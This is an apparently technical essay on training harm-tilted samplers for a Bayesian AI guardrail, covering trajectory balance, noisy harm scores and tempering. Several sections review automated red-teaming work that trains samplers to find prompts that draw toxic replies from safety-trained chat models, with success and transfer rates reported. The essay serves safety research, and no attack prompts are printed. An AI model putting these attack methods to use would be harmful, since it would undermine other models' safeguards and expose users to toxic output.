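A hypothesis that predicts no harm has a reward of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Whitammer and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the reward. If the constant is added to the harm score, its size matters. Adding 0.001 to every h in the example adds 0.001 to a total of 0.00129, so about 44% of the draws would then come from the plain posterior. Adding a billionth instead leaves the target almost unchanged, but a harmless hypothesis then has a log harm score of −20.7, and its squared error can be far larger than the others in a batch. A plausibility floor causes the same problem because it also sets rewards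 to zero.

The network can build some hypotheses in more than one order. For example, it can add the arrows of a three-arrow causal diagram in six orders, and the diagram's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all six. Trajectory balance uses a second set of probabilities to divide the reward among the orders. In the simplest version, the target for each order is a sixth of R(H). Text written from left to right has only one order, so the formula above doesn't need this second set.

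### What Z measures

For the product target, Z is the sum of prior times likelihood times harm over all hypotheses. Taking out the common factor gives

Z = P(data) × expected harm

The first factor is the evidence, the overall probability of the data. The second is the number the guardrail needs. To isolate it, engineers could train a second sampler without the harm score, much as Goliński and colleagues do, and subtract its log Z, which is log P(data), from the first sampler's. The result is sensitive to small relative errors in either log Z. With a large dataset, log P(data) might be −50,000, while the logarithm of expected harm in the example is −6.65. An error of 0.7 in either log Z would double or halve the estimate.

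Z also changes with every action and context, because h does. If leaving the valve alone is a thousand times safer than opening it, Z is a thousand times smaller for leaving it alone, and log Z is lower by 6.9. One learned number can't fit both actions, since the sampler's probabilities must sum to 1 for each. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*, point out that engineers can replace the number with a network that takes the condition as input and outputs log Z. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes a language model trained with this kind of normalizer, conditioned on the prompt.

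A guardrail could also use such a network to compare actions, without a second sampler. P(data) is the same for all actions, so the difference between the log Z of opening the valve and the log Z of leaving it alone is the logarithm of the ratio of their expected harms. But the comparison depends on the sampler's coverage. If the network never draws the explanation under which opening the valve is dangerous, the learned log Z for that action will also be too low.

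Learning Z also causes trouble in practice. Kwon and colleagues tested trajectory balance on building molecules from ten fragments, with ten choices for each, or ten billion possible sequences. Training failed to converge when they started the learned constant at 0, and began to converge only when they started it at 10. Whitammer and colleagues train log Z with a higher learning rate than the rest of the network.

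Engineers can also train the sampler without estimating Z, by drawing a batch of hypotheses and minimizing the variance of log q(H) − log R(H) across it. This works because, if the sampler is correct, that difference equals −log Z for every hypothesis. Venkatraman and colleagues recommend this method especially for samplers that take a condition as input. The hypotheses being compared must then share the same action and context, or the variance will include real differences in Z. When training succeeds, the difference settles at −log Z, so a guardrail can still calculate Z from it.

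### Two sources for the plausibility factor

The training step above computes the prior and the likelihood directly. This works when a hypothesis is a formal model, such as a causal diagram with a specified noise distribution, because a program can calculate the probability of the data under that model. It is much harder when the hypothesis is a sentence, such as "the valve feeds gas into the tank", and the data are years of logs.

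The alternative is to reuse a sampler that somebody has already trained on the plain posterior. Call its probabilities q₀(H). Venkatraman and colleagues propose a loss for this purpose, relative trajectory balance, which in this setting is

(log Z + log q(H) − log q₀(H) − log h(H))²

The new sampler starts as a copy of the old one, and training shifts it towards hypotheses with higher harm scores. If the old sampler, q₀, equals the posterior, the result is the same product as before. Because the old sampler's probabilities already add up to 1 and P(data) has dropped out, Z is now the expected harm itself, which is convenient for a guardrail. The orders in which a diagram can grow also need no special treatment, because the loss compares the two samplers along the same order.

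The drawback is that the new sampler also misses whatever the old one missed. Suppose q₀ gives D a probability of one in a billion instead of 0.0009. After weighting by D's harm score of 0.9 and normalizing, D's share of the new target is about one in 530,000, when it should be 63%. Training could reach zero loss on every hypothesis, including D, and the sampler would still almost never give the guardrail its most important explanation. The learned Z, which estimates expected harm, would be 0.00048 instead of 0.00129.

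The relative trajectory balance experiments don't test this case. In one, the old sampler produced points in 25 clusters and the new target kept nine. The new sampler reproduced all nine well, but the old sampler already covered them. Venkatraman and colleagues also reported that reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the old sampler matched the target poorly. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) traced this to a mistake in the reward. With the reward corrected, a simple reinforcement learning method recovered the target about as accurately as relative trajectory balance did.

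In another experiment, closer to finding explanations, Venkatraman and colleagues trained a language model to write the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story, given the other four. The target multiplied the model's own probability for a sentence by the probability that the known ending would follow it. A harm-tilted sampler must likewise find something plausible that would lead to a specified outcome, with harm in place of the ending. On a measure of similarity to the sentence a person had written, the trained model scored 0.156, against 0.092 for the same model when simply prompted with both ends of the story. Ordinary training on 50 times as many examples gave 0.182. So the method can train a model to work backwards from an outcome in text. But the score compares each sentence with a single human answer, and doesn't measure whether the model found all the plausible ways to reach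 the ending.

Direct scoring seems better wherever the likelihood can be computed. Builders can still save time by starting from a copy of the old sampler, as long as the reward comes from the prior and likelihood rather than q₀. The old sampler's mistakes then affect where training begins, and may slow it down a great deal, but they are no longer part of the target.

### When the harm score is noisy

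So far each hypothesis has had one exact harm score. In practice the score may come from a simulation with random inputs, or from a language model whose answers vary. If a hypothesis scores 0.9 half the time and 0.001 the other half, its average score is about 0.45, and one might expect the sampler to treat it as if it always scored 0.45.

When the harm score h is random, training fits the average of log h, because the loss is a squared error in the logarithm of the score. *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (2023) proves more generally that, with a random reward R, the sampler learns to produce objects in proportion to exp(average of log R), which is the geometric mean of R. If a hypothesis scores 0.9 half the time and 0.001 the other half, its geometric mean is 0.03 but its average is 0.45, so the sampler gives it a fifteenth of the weight it should have.

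The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean, so noise can only reduce a hypothesis's weight, which is the wrong direction of error for a guardrail. If, under a hypothesis, whether the action sets off a disaster depends on conditions nobody can predict, the hypothesis's scores will vary a lot, and the sampler will undersample it in favor of hypotheses with steadier scores.

Simulations that return only "harm" or "no harm" are the worst case. Suppose the program records harm as 1 and no harm as one in a million, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A hypothesis that leads to harm in half of the simulations should score 0.5, but the sampler learns 0.001. Something similar would happen if the program picked a different reading of "harm" at each training step. A hypothesis that predicts catastrophe on one reading and no harm on another would get very little weight, although Bengio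 wanted a guardrail to take every plausible reading seriously.

The remedy is to average several scores before taking the logarithm. With the scores of 0.9 and 0.001, averaging two at a time raises the learned value from 0.03 to 0.12, and averaging ten at a time raises it to 0.42. Averaging ten requires ten evaluations per hypothesis, which may take a lot of computation if each one is a long simulation. If a hypothesis states its probability of harm explicitly, the averaging is unnecessary.

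### Stable-GFlowNet

The most detailed measurements of these problems come from Stable-GFlowNet, Kwon and colleagues' sampler of test prompts for language models. Its reward is the average toxicity of another model's replies to a prompt, which is noisy because the same prompt can produce different replies. The results are evidence about how well the training works, not about whether a sampler would find true explanations.

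Kwon and colleagues argue that a learned Z makes training unstable, and that the instability leads samplers to settle on a few kinds of prompt. Their loss compares two draws at a time:

[ log (q(H₁) / q(H₂)) − log (R(H₁) / R(H₂)) ]²

Z is the same for both, so it cancels. In the hypothesis example, D should come up nine times as often as A, and the loss is zero when it does. The average of this loss over pairs is twice the variance of log q − log R, so it has the same solution as ordinary trajectory balance, provided the sampler gives every object some probability. The program compares all the pairs in a batch, but each comparison is a simple subtraction, and a training step took about as long as before (4.4 seconds, compared with 4.7).

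They also add a noise filter that skips any pair whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.5, because such a small difference may be pure chance. Skipping pairs doesn't change the solution as long as a chain of remaining comparisons connects every object to every other. For example, the filter would skip the pair A and B because they have almost the same p × h, but the program still compares each of them with D, which fixes their relative weights.

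The filter removes small fluctuations but lets through the large ones, which matter most for harm scores. A hypothesis whose score jumps between 0.9 and 0.001 produces a difference of 6.8 in log reward, which easily passes the threshold. The filter also doesn't correct the bias towards the geometric mean.

Kwon and colleagues tested each part separately. They drew 1,024 prompts from each trained sampler, counted a prompt as successful if the average toxicity of five replies exceeded 0.5, and grouped similar successes together. The table gives the number of distinct successful prompts for four versions of the reward:

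| Reward | Standard loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm alone | 0 | 0 |
| Harm × reference likelihood | 14 | 20 |
| Harm, with a floor on the whole prompt's log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Harm, with a floor on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

When the target included only harm, both samplers produced gibberish, which is good evidence that a sampler needs some plausibility term, whichever loss trains it. The choice of plausibility term also mattered more than the choice of loss. Under the standard loss, replacing the product with a floor on the least likely tokens raised the count from 14 to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss raised it from 14 to 20 with the product and from 67 to 108 with the floor.

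A strange but effective prompt is as valuable as an ordinary one, but an explanation that is a tenth as probable contributes only a tenth as much to the expected harm. So a floor working for prompts does not show that a guardrail should use one. The product may also do better with other exponents.

The second comparison kept the floor on the least likely tokens and varied only the loss:

| Loss | Distinct successes | Success rate |
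|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a learned Z | 67 | 85.8% |
| Difference from the batch mean | 106 | 91.4% |
| Difference from the batch median | 110 | 86.7% |
| Pairwise | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pairwise with the noise filter | 121 | 92.2% |

Removing the learned Z helped, but the pairwise form added nothing over subtracting the batch mean, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. They credit the further gain to the filter, which needs pairs to work. That gain is less certain, because the table has no error bars and the full method's count in the main experiment varied by about 13 from run to run, as much as the difference between 108 and 121.

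Across three runs of each method in the main experiment, Stable-GFlowNet found an average of 134 distinct successful prompts and an earlier GFlowNet sampler found about 18, although more than 90% of the prompts from both succeeded. Success rate is therefore a very poor measure of how much of the target a sampler has found. The counts depend on how the prompts are grouped, but Stable-GFlowNet also found more under two other grouping methods, by 81 to 18 and by 88 to 15.

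Kwon and colleagues also trained the target model to refuse the prompts that one sampler had found, then tested it on the other sampler's prompts. After training on the earlier sampler's prompts, the model still failed on 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's. After training on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, it failed on only 0.03% of the earlier sampler's. This is more convincing evidence than counting groups that the earlier sampler had missed modes, because the 22.5% measures actual failures that training on its prompts didn't prevent.

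A small artificial problem shows the same thing more directly. The target was a grid of 256 squares with four peaks, and the program multiplied each reward by random noise. All the losses came close to the target overall, but the standard loss underexplored one peak, while the pairwise loss captured it fairly well. Making the filter too strict hurt training. With a threshold of 3, training was unstable and slow but ended in roughly the right place. Above 3, training failed because too few comparisons remained to link the squares together.

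None of this corrects a harm score that is consistently wrong. Kwon and colleagues state that their method can't fix a classifier's biases, so training won't push the sampler towards kinds of harm that the classifier fails to recognize. For a guardrail, an example would be a hypothesis that describes a catastrophe but gets a low harm score.

### Is a harm score compatible with Scientist AI?

The Scientist AI design seems to forbid this kind of training. Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in the training process reward or select a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired. They worry that a network rewarded for its effects on the world would learn to steer it. A harm-tilted sampler gets a higher reward for explanations that predict more harm. Deleu and colleagues also prove that relative trajectory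 balance is the same loss, up to a constant factor, as Trust-PCL, a reinforcement learning method. In reinforcement learning terms, the log harm score is the reward, and a penalty keeps the sampler close to the plain posterior.

Whether the sampler can gain by causing harm depends on what determines its reward, not on whether the training is called reinforcement learning. Deleu and colleagues cite earlier work that found a reinforcement learning counterpart for every GFlowNet loss, so even a sampler trained on the plain posterior has one. A harm score depends on a hypothesis, an action and a context, and a program can compute it before deployment. The sampler can increase its reward only by proposing hypotheses that predict harm, not by causing it.

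Bengio and colleagues likewise allow training on questions about harmful outcomes, including the outcomes of releasing the system's own answers, but forbid selecting a Predictor because it brings about some outcome. Training on the product target seems to be allowed, because it amounts to asking which explanations are likely under the posterior if the action caused harm.

The formal version of the rule is stricter. A training objective is consequence-invariant if it gives a Predictor the same score after any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Suppose a fair coin toss next week will decide whether a tank bursts. Swapping heads and tails swaps "the tank bursts" with "the tank holds", so an objective that gives more weight to accuracy on the first than on the second will change under the swap. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior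 itself is consequence-invariant. They also require a minimum share of training questions to be about harm, but the mix of questions must stay the same under every permitted rearrangement.

On this reading, a sampler trained only to explain harm would fail the formal test, even though its target is a genuine conditional probability. A sampler that takes the event as an input could pass if its training gave equal weight to explaining why the tank burst and why it held. This would require spending computation on explaining harmless events. The amount depends on how many events are interchangeable with the harmful one, which Bengio and colleagues don't work out. They also leave open exactly how the informal and formal rules relate, and say that the formal one is hard to check from a system's behavior.

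Placing a harm-tilted sampler in the Explainer does not clearly exempt it from the rule about the Predictor, because in the paper's notation the Predictor's answer includes any averaging over the Explainer's proposals. The Explainer also chooses statements for the Predictor to learn from during training, so a harm-tilted Explainer would influence what the Predictor learns about, although the correct answer to each question would stay the same. A better defense of harm-tilting is that it serves accuracy. Bengio and colleagues allow learned components to choose which tools to use, as long as success is defined as improving the training objective. The harm-tilted target is the best distribution for estimating expected harm, so a proposal network trained purely to make harm estimates accurate would tend towards it anyway.

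The Explainer as defined isn't quite sufficient, though, because the Predictor samples the truth values of the proposed statements. Even if the Explainer proposed the right statement, "the valve feeds gas into the tank", the Predictor would sample it as true only once in a thousand draws. The system could evaluate both possibilities for a single statement, but 30 statements have about a billion combinations of truth values. The harm tilt would therefore have to apply to the truth values as well, with weights to correct for the tilt when averaging.

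Giving the harm-tilted sampler its own weights would remove much of the remaining worry. Bengio and colleagues describe a way to train explanations of past data separately from predictions about the future, so that errors in the predictions can't alter the explanations. Relative trajectory balance suits this approach because it freezes the posterior sampler and applies the harm score only to a copy. But the copy also misses any modes that the posterior sampler missed. A separate sampler that computes prior times likelihood directly would avoid this problem when that calculation is feasible.

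Engineers would clearly violate the rule if they later trained the sampler on what happened after its explanations led to a veto, or kept whichever version had the fewest accidents during deployment. They would have good reason to want to, since accidents are evidence that the sampler is missing something. Under the rule, they could instead add the accident reports to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary observations for the next system to explain.

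## Tempering plausibility, harm or both

A perfectly trained sampler for the product target draws D about 63% of the time and E only 8%, although E predicts harm with near certainty. Engineers who want a different mix can raise either factor to a power before training:

target(H) ∝ p(H)^b × h(H)^a

Here the powers a and b are positive numbers (a no longer stands for the action), and both equal 1 in the plain product. Raising a factor to a power is called tempering. A power above 1 sharpens the factor by exaggerating the differences between hypotheses, and a power below 1 flattens it. Many papers use a temperature instead, which is one divided by the power, so a low temperature means a sharp distribution.

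### Powers of each factor

The choice of factor matters more than the size of the power:

| Target | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p × h | 7.0% | 6.9% | 15.5% | 62.8% | 7.7% | 0.08% |
| p² × h² | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.5% | 90.9% | 1.4% | ≈ 0 |
| p × h² | ≈ 0 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.1% |
| p × √h | 63.5% | 19.8% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| p² × h | 88.4% | 8.6% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.01% | ≈ 0 |
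| √p × h | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 96.2% |

Squaring the whole product keeps the ranking and widens every gap in relative terms. D already had the highest probability, so it rises to 91%, while E falls from 7.7% to 1.4%.

Squaring harm alone barely changes the weights of D and E, whose harm scores are close to 1, but it divides C's weight by 50 and A's by 10,000. The sampler then draws D 88% of the time and E 12%. This row looks the most useful for a guardrail that needs samples of the severe explanations. But C almost disappears, although it accounts for 15.5% of the expected harm, so anyone estimating expected harm from these draws must correct for the extra power.

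Taking the square root of plausibility makes most of the draws come from F. Each member of F goes from a plausibility of 10^(−12) to a weight of 10^(−6), and there are a million of them, so together they weigh 1. D's weight is 0.03 × 0.9, or 0.027. F already takes half the draws when b falls to about 0.66, well before it reaches 0.5, the value for the square root.

Raising harm to a power is much safer because h can't exceed 1. With b fixed at 1, E doesn't overtake D until a reaches 23, and F doesn't overtake E until a is about 460. Plausibility has no comparable limit, since a hypothesis can be arbitrarily implausible and there can be any number of equally implausible ones.

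The general formula equals (p × h^(a/b))^b, so the ratio a/b determines which hypotheses rank highest, and b determines how strongly the sampler favors them. If a/b is 2, for example, a tenfold increase in harm offsets a hundredfold drop in plausibility.

### The exponential tilt and equally harmful explanations

The exponential target, p × exp(h/β), has its own temperature, β. In the earlier table, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raised D's share from 0.2% to 71%. At β = 0.01, E gets 97%, F gets 2.6% and D falls back to 0.1%, close to its share under the plain posterior. An engineer who kept lowering β to find more harmful explanations would therefore rarely sample D, which contributes most of the expected harm.

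GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show how to predict such switches. They study language models trained to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, as measured by KL divergence. The best possible result of that training is the exponential target, with the reference model in place of p. Two items then have equal probability when

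h₂ − h₁ = β × (log p₁ − log p₂)

In a small test, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the formula predicted a switch at a β of about 0.132. The trained policy switched at a β between 0.15 and 0.10.

Applying the formula to the table shows that D overtakes A when β falls below 0.13, E overtakes D below 0.041, and F as a group overtakes E below about 0.002. So D is the most common explanation only when β is between 0.041 and 0.13. This range depends on the plausibilities and harm scores, which change from one action to the next, and a guardrail wouldn't know them in advance.

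If two hypotheses are equally harmful, the left side of the formula is zero, so no β can make them tie unless they are equally plausible. Suppose a hypothesis G has the same harm score as D, 0.9, but a hundredth of its plausibility. The tilt multiplies both weights by exp(0.9/β), which cancels in their ratio. G therefore comes up once for every hundred draws of D at every β, though lowering β can make both more common relative to A. The ratio between G and D is also the same under p × h^a for every a. Only the power on plausibility changes it. With √p, G comes up once for every ten draws of D.

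GX-Chen and colleagues prove this result and confirm it in a simulation, where training never favored the less likely of two equally good answers. They regard it as a defect. In mathematics, for instance, every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1, and a correct answer is useful even if the reference model would rarely write it. For a guardrail's hypotheses, the same behavior is mostly desirable, because p measures how likely an explanation is to be true. If G is as harmful as D but a hundredth as likely, it should get a hundredth of the attention.

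Their remedy would be dangerous here for the same reason. It adjusts the reward so that every answer above a quality threshold gets the same target probability as the most likely good answer. They report that this improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules. With a threshold of 0.5 on the harm score, it would give D, E and each of the million members of F the same weight, so almost every draw would come from F. A guardrail could use this remedy only with a plausibility floor.

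Reversing the KL penalty doesn't help either, although people often expect KL(p ‖ q) to cover more modes than KL(q ‖ p), the penalty that produces the exponential target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best distribution under KL(p ‖ q) is β × p/(Λ − h), where Λ is just above the highest harm score and set so that the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1, F would get 90% of the draws, A 9% and D 0.09%.

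*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every option the reference model could produce keeps a probability above zero. That probability can still be too small for the option ever to appear in practice. At β = 0.01, A's is about 10^(−39). *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that a KL penalty only counteracts it, so the penalty's strength needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to sampling in proportion to reward, as in a GFlowNet. The reward would still have to include plausibility, or F would again be the most probable option.

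### Wide modes and narrow modes

So far each hypothesis has been a single item with its own weight. A mode can also be a cluster of similar hypotheses, and then tempering changes its weight according to how spread out it is. Tawn, Roberts and Rosenthal (2018), in *Weight-Preserving Simulated Tempering*, give the rule for Gaussian modes that lie far apart. If a mode has weight w and the same width σ in each of d dimensions, then under a power b its weight becomes proportional to

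w^b × σ^(d(1−b))

The height of each mode's peak is proportional to w/σ^d, and raising it to the power b gives w^b/σ^(db). The power also stretches every mode by the same factor, so each mode's volume is still proportional to σ^d. Multiplying height by volume gives the formula.

If a ten-dimensional distribution has two modes of equal weight, one twice as wide as the other, taking the square root of its density makes the wide mode outweigh the narrow one by 2^5, or 32 to 1. In a hundred dimensions the ratio is about 10^15 to 1. Squaring the density instead makes the narrow mode outweigh the wide one, by 1,024 to 1 in ten dimensions.

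For explanations with different structures, the number of variants plays the same role as width. If n equally plausible variants share a total weight w, each has weight w/n, and under a power b they add up to w^b × n^(1−b). For F, the wide mode in the example, w is 10^(−6) and n is a million, so the square root gives 0.001 × 1,000, or 1, as before. A real version of F might be a vague story, such as sabotage at the plant, with many variants in who did it and how. Flattening favors stories like that over a specific claim about one valve.

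Sharpening plausibility causes the opposite problem. Suppose someone again splits D into a hundred equally plausible variants. Under p² × h², D's total weight falls to a hundredth of what it was, its share drops from 91% to 9%, and C has the largest share, at 55%. Under p × h², as under the plain product, the split doesn't change D's total weight or share. With any other power on plausibility, the result depends on how finely the hypothesis language divides explanations into variants, which is probably the best reason to leave that power at 1 and temper only the harm score.

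Tawn and colleagues modified simulated tempering, an MCMC method that repeatedly flattens and sharpens its target so that the chain can cross between modes. When the target is flat, the wide modes hold nearly all the weight, so the chain seldom returns to a narrow one, and the running time can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. To correct this, they multiply the tempered density by the height of the nearest peak raised to the power 1 − b, which for Gaussian modes keeps every weight at w. In their simulations, the chain then moved between modes much more successfully.

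The remedy requires knowing where the modes are. Tawn and colleagues accept this because, if nobody can find the modes, there is little hope of measuring their relative weights. That is reasonable for statistics, but for a guardrail, the main danger is a mode nobody has found. According to *Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling* (2026), all the widely used tempering methods still mix slowly when separated modes have different scales. Its alternative runs a separate, confined chain for each mode at each temperature, so someone again has to locate the modes first.

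### Searching for the most cautious theory

Raising the whole product to a higher power concentrates the sampler on the single hypothesis with the largest p × h, which is the cautious theory behind one of the Bayesian Oracle bounds. D's share rises from 63% at the first power to 91% at the second and 99.6% at the fourth. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists finding this theory efficiently as an open problem, because the guardrail has to repeat the search for each action at run time. The paper suggests training a network to sample theories at a low or gradually falling temperature.

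In the example, a low temperature gains little. Five draws from the plain product include D with a probability of 99.3%, and a program can compute p × h for each draw and keep the largest. Sharpening is more useful when a huge number of hypotheses share the weight. If F had a billion members, it would account for 44% of the draws under the product and almost none under the squared product. But sharpening also hides E, which is a problem for a guardrail that uses a credible set. Such a guardrail needs the highest harm score among the plausible theories, so a plausibility floor and a high power on harm alone would work better.

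Very sharp targets are hard to train on. The trajectory balance loss squares an error in the log reward, and raising the reward to the tenth power multiplies every difference between log rewards by ten. If the network starts far from the target, its squared errors can therefore be up to a hundred times as large. It also rarely samples the few hypotheses with high reward.

Annealing is the usual answer. Training starts with a flat target and sharpens it in stages, so that each stage supplies a starting point for the next. Optimizers have used the idea for decades. For a harm-tilted target, the flat end needs some care. If engineers anneal the whole product and start from its square root, 93% of the early draws are members of F. If they keep plausibility at full power and raise only the power on harm, the draws change like this:

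| Power on harm (a) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of D | 0.09% | 0.8% | 6% | 29% | 63% |

F's share stays at or below 0.1% at every stage, and no stage multiplies D's share by more than about nine. But the first stage is the plain posterior, so if the sampler misses D there, the later stages cannot amplify it.

A temperature-conditional GFlowNet learns all the stages at once by taking the power as an extra input and learning to sample in proportion to the reward raised to that power. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2023) train one in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* by picking a power at random and applying the trajectory balance loss, with log Z as a learned function of the power. They hope that what the network learns from flat targets, which are easier, will carry over to sharp ones.

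In their experiments, the obvious design was harder to train than a separate network for each power, because the same weights had to produce very different outputs for different powers. They therefore had the network score each possible next piece as usual, then divide the scores by a number computed from the power. This small calculation lets the power directly adjust how decisive all the network's choices are. With this change, the loss fell quickly and smoothly. The network also got better at producing new high-reward objects from a fixed dataset, and in biological and chemical tasks it found more modes than several alternatives, including MCMC.

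Kim and colleagues mention earlier uses in scheduling and in phylogenetics, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees. Phylogenetics is closer to a guardrail's problem, since an evolutionary tree is an explanation of genetic data, but none of these samplers has a harm score.

Their networks temper the whole reward. For a guardrail, it would make more sense to fix b at 1 and give the network a, the power on harm, as an input. Subtracting the network's log Z at a = 0 from its value at a = 1 would then give the logarithm of the expected harm, so one network could replace the two samplers that Goliński and colleagues' approach requires. Nobody appears to have tried this. The estimate would still omit any explanation that the network missed at every power.

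### Separate temperatures for toxicity and likelihood

The best measured case of tempering two factors separately is *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, which trains a sampler of test prompts. Its reward for a prompt is

R = toxicity^(1/β) × likelihood^(1/γ)

Toxicity is a classifier's probability that the target model's reply is toxic, averaged on a log scale over five replies. Likelihood is the prompt's probability under a reference language model, which measures how natural the wording is, not whether it is true. The standard settings were β = 0.1 and γ = 1, which weight each prompt by its toxicity to the tenth power times its likelihood. In the A to F example, these powers would give D 77% of the draws, E 22% and F 0.25%.

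Lee and colleagues started from GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They first trained it briefly on 3,003 toxic prompts from existing datasets, then for 5,000 steps with the trajectory balance loss. The five target models included GPT-2 itself, and only some of them had safety training.

They found the two temperatures very hard to balance. One illustration compares three grammatical prompts that the classifier rated as almost equally toxic. Their log-likelihoods were about −83, −88 and −26, so with γ = 1 the third prompt gets more than 10^24 times the weight of either of the others. Lowering β hardly helps because, as GX-Chen and colleagues later explained, items with equal rewards keep their relative weights. Raising γ to 10 would cut the advantage over the first prompt to about 300, but it would also let in more gibberish.

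To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues trained separate samplers with β set to 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.1, and also to 1.0. For each sampler they recorded the share of toxic prompts and how diverse the prompts were, measured by their distance from each other in a numerical representation of their meaning. No setting did well on both measures, as the samplers produced either many toxic prompts that were much alike or diverse prompts that mostly failed.

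### Retraining on the collected prompts

Lee and colleagues addressed this by adding a second stage of training. During the first stage, they stored every prompt with a toxicity above 0.7 and a log-likelihood above −100. They then discarded the trained sampler, went back to the model as it was before the first stage, and trained it to imitate the stored prompts, all weighted equally.

The largest reported gain was on Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model with safety training. Retraining the sampler raised the share of its prompts that drew a toxic reply from 11.57% to 85.16%, averaged over five runs of 1,024 prompts. It also made the results far less sensitive to β, and the prompts stayed diverse. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the target, retraining took about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first stage.

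The retrained sampler's prompts also worked on ten other models that had played no part in training, with success rates between 23% and 77%, compared with 4% to 44% before retraining. A reinforcement learning method that only maximized reward reached 98% on Gemma-2b-it by producing nearly the same prompt every time, but that prompt never worked on nine of the ten other models.

The second stage has a different target from the first, so the jump from 12% to 85% doesn't show a better fit to the tempered target. The second stage replaces both powers with floors and treats every prompt above them alike. Some of the first stage's failures may even have been correct samples from the tempered target. Raising toxicity to the tenth power cuts the weight of a prompt with a toxicity of 0.01 by a factor of 10^20, but that prompt still outweighs a toxic one if its likelihood is 10^24 times higher. Lee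 and colleagues suggest another cause, that safety-trained models give toxic replies so rarely that the sampler gets little signal, but the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

A guardrail could copy the second stage by storing every hypothesis that passes both a plausibility floor and a harm floor. In the example, floors of 10^(−5) and 0.7 would keep only D and E. The retrained sampler would then draw D and E about equally often, so its frequencies would no longer reflect how plausible they are. There would also be no learned Z from which to read the expected harm, so the guardrail would have to compute p × h for each draw separately. That is acceptable for a veto based on one dangerous hypothesis, but less so for an estimate of average risk.

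Retraining also depends entirely on what the first stage finds. In Lee and colleagues' tests against Llama-2-7b-chat, a GFlowNet first stage collected 9,021 prompts that passed the floors. When they used a different reinforcement learning method instead, it collected none, so there was nothing to imitate.

The stored collection can also be reused, which may suit guardrails better than prompt testing. To attack a new model, Lee and colleagues rescored the old prompts against it, kept the ones that passed, and repeated only the second stage. This worked much better than reusing the old sampler unchanged. Each new action a guardrail faces changes the harm scores but usually not the plausibilities, so its engineers could keep a library of plausible explanations and rescore only their harm. However, the library might lack explanations that looked harmless for every earlier action.

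High powers also magnify errors in the harm score. When Lee and colleagues trained a sampler against Llama-2-7b-chat with a weaker toxicity classifier, it learned prompts that the classifier scored as high as 0.96 even though Llama had refused to answer them. A stronger classifier scored the same exchanges at 0.02 or less. No temperature would have corrected this, because the error was in the reward the sampler was trained on.

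### What later work changed

Retraining preserved less variety than the original measurements suggested. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) reran the two-stage method and found that its prompts clustered in a few categories of harm, such as requests for private information. The usual diversity score did not detect this, because differently worded prompts can fall into the same category. Yun and colleagues proposed counting differences between harm categories instead, and the two-stage method did poorly on that measure.

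Their own method changes the reward during training and leaves the temperature alone. Every so often they train the target model to refuse the prompts found so far and restart the sampler from its original state. Repeating those prompts no longer earns a reward, so the sampler has to look for different ones. Diversity stopped rising after about five rounds, and the extra work added only 6% to the training time.

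Yun and colleagues then tested each method's prompts on a model trained to refuse the other method's prompts. The new method's prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time and the older method's 0.07%. Evidently, a sampler can collect thousands of effective prompts, be retrained on them to smooth its distribution, and still miss whole categories.

Kwon and colleagues went further in 2026 and replaced the power on likelihood with a floor. The temperature β matters much less in the two later papers. It still controls how strongly a sampler prefers toxic prompts to mild ones, but the largest gains in variety came from changing the form of the reward or removing it for what the sampler had already found.

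The second idea carries over to hypotheses fairly easily. Training on a dangerous explanation can't make it false, but engineers can record it, set its reward to zero and train the sampler again. If D and E were removed from the example, the plain product would give C 53% of the draws and F only 0.3%. With plausibility flattened, the sampler would instead draw F most often.

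## Mixing the harm-tilted target with the plain posterior

A hypothesis with a harm score of zero gets a weight of zero, whatever power engineers raise the score to. A guardrail that samples only from the harm-tilted target will therefore never sample a hypothesis that was wrongly given a score of zero. The obvious protection is to draw some hypotheses from the plain posterior as well.

### Mixtures, additive floors and mixed training data

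Engineers could mean three different things by mixing. One is to sample from a mixture of the two distributions, choosing the plain posterior with probability λ and the harm-tilted target otherwise:

m(H) = λ × p(H) + (1 − λ) × p(H) × h(H) / Z

Here Z is the expected harm, 0.00129 in the A to F example. Another way to mix the two is to add a small constant ε to every harm score, as engineers may already do to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and train on p × (ε + h). Engineers can also keep the target unchanged and mix the sources of the training hypotheses. This affects how well a real network learns, but not the ideal solution.

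The additive floor is a mixture too. The reward p × (ε + h) is the sum of ε × p, which totals ε over all hypotheses, and p × h, which totals Z. A perfectly trained sampler therefore behaves as if it chose the plain posterior with probability

ε / (ε + Z)

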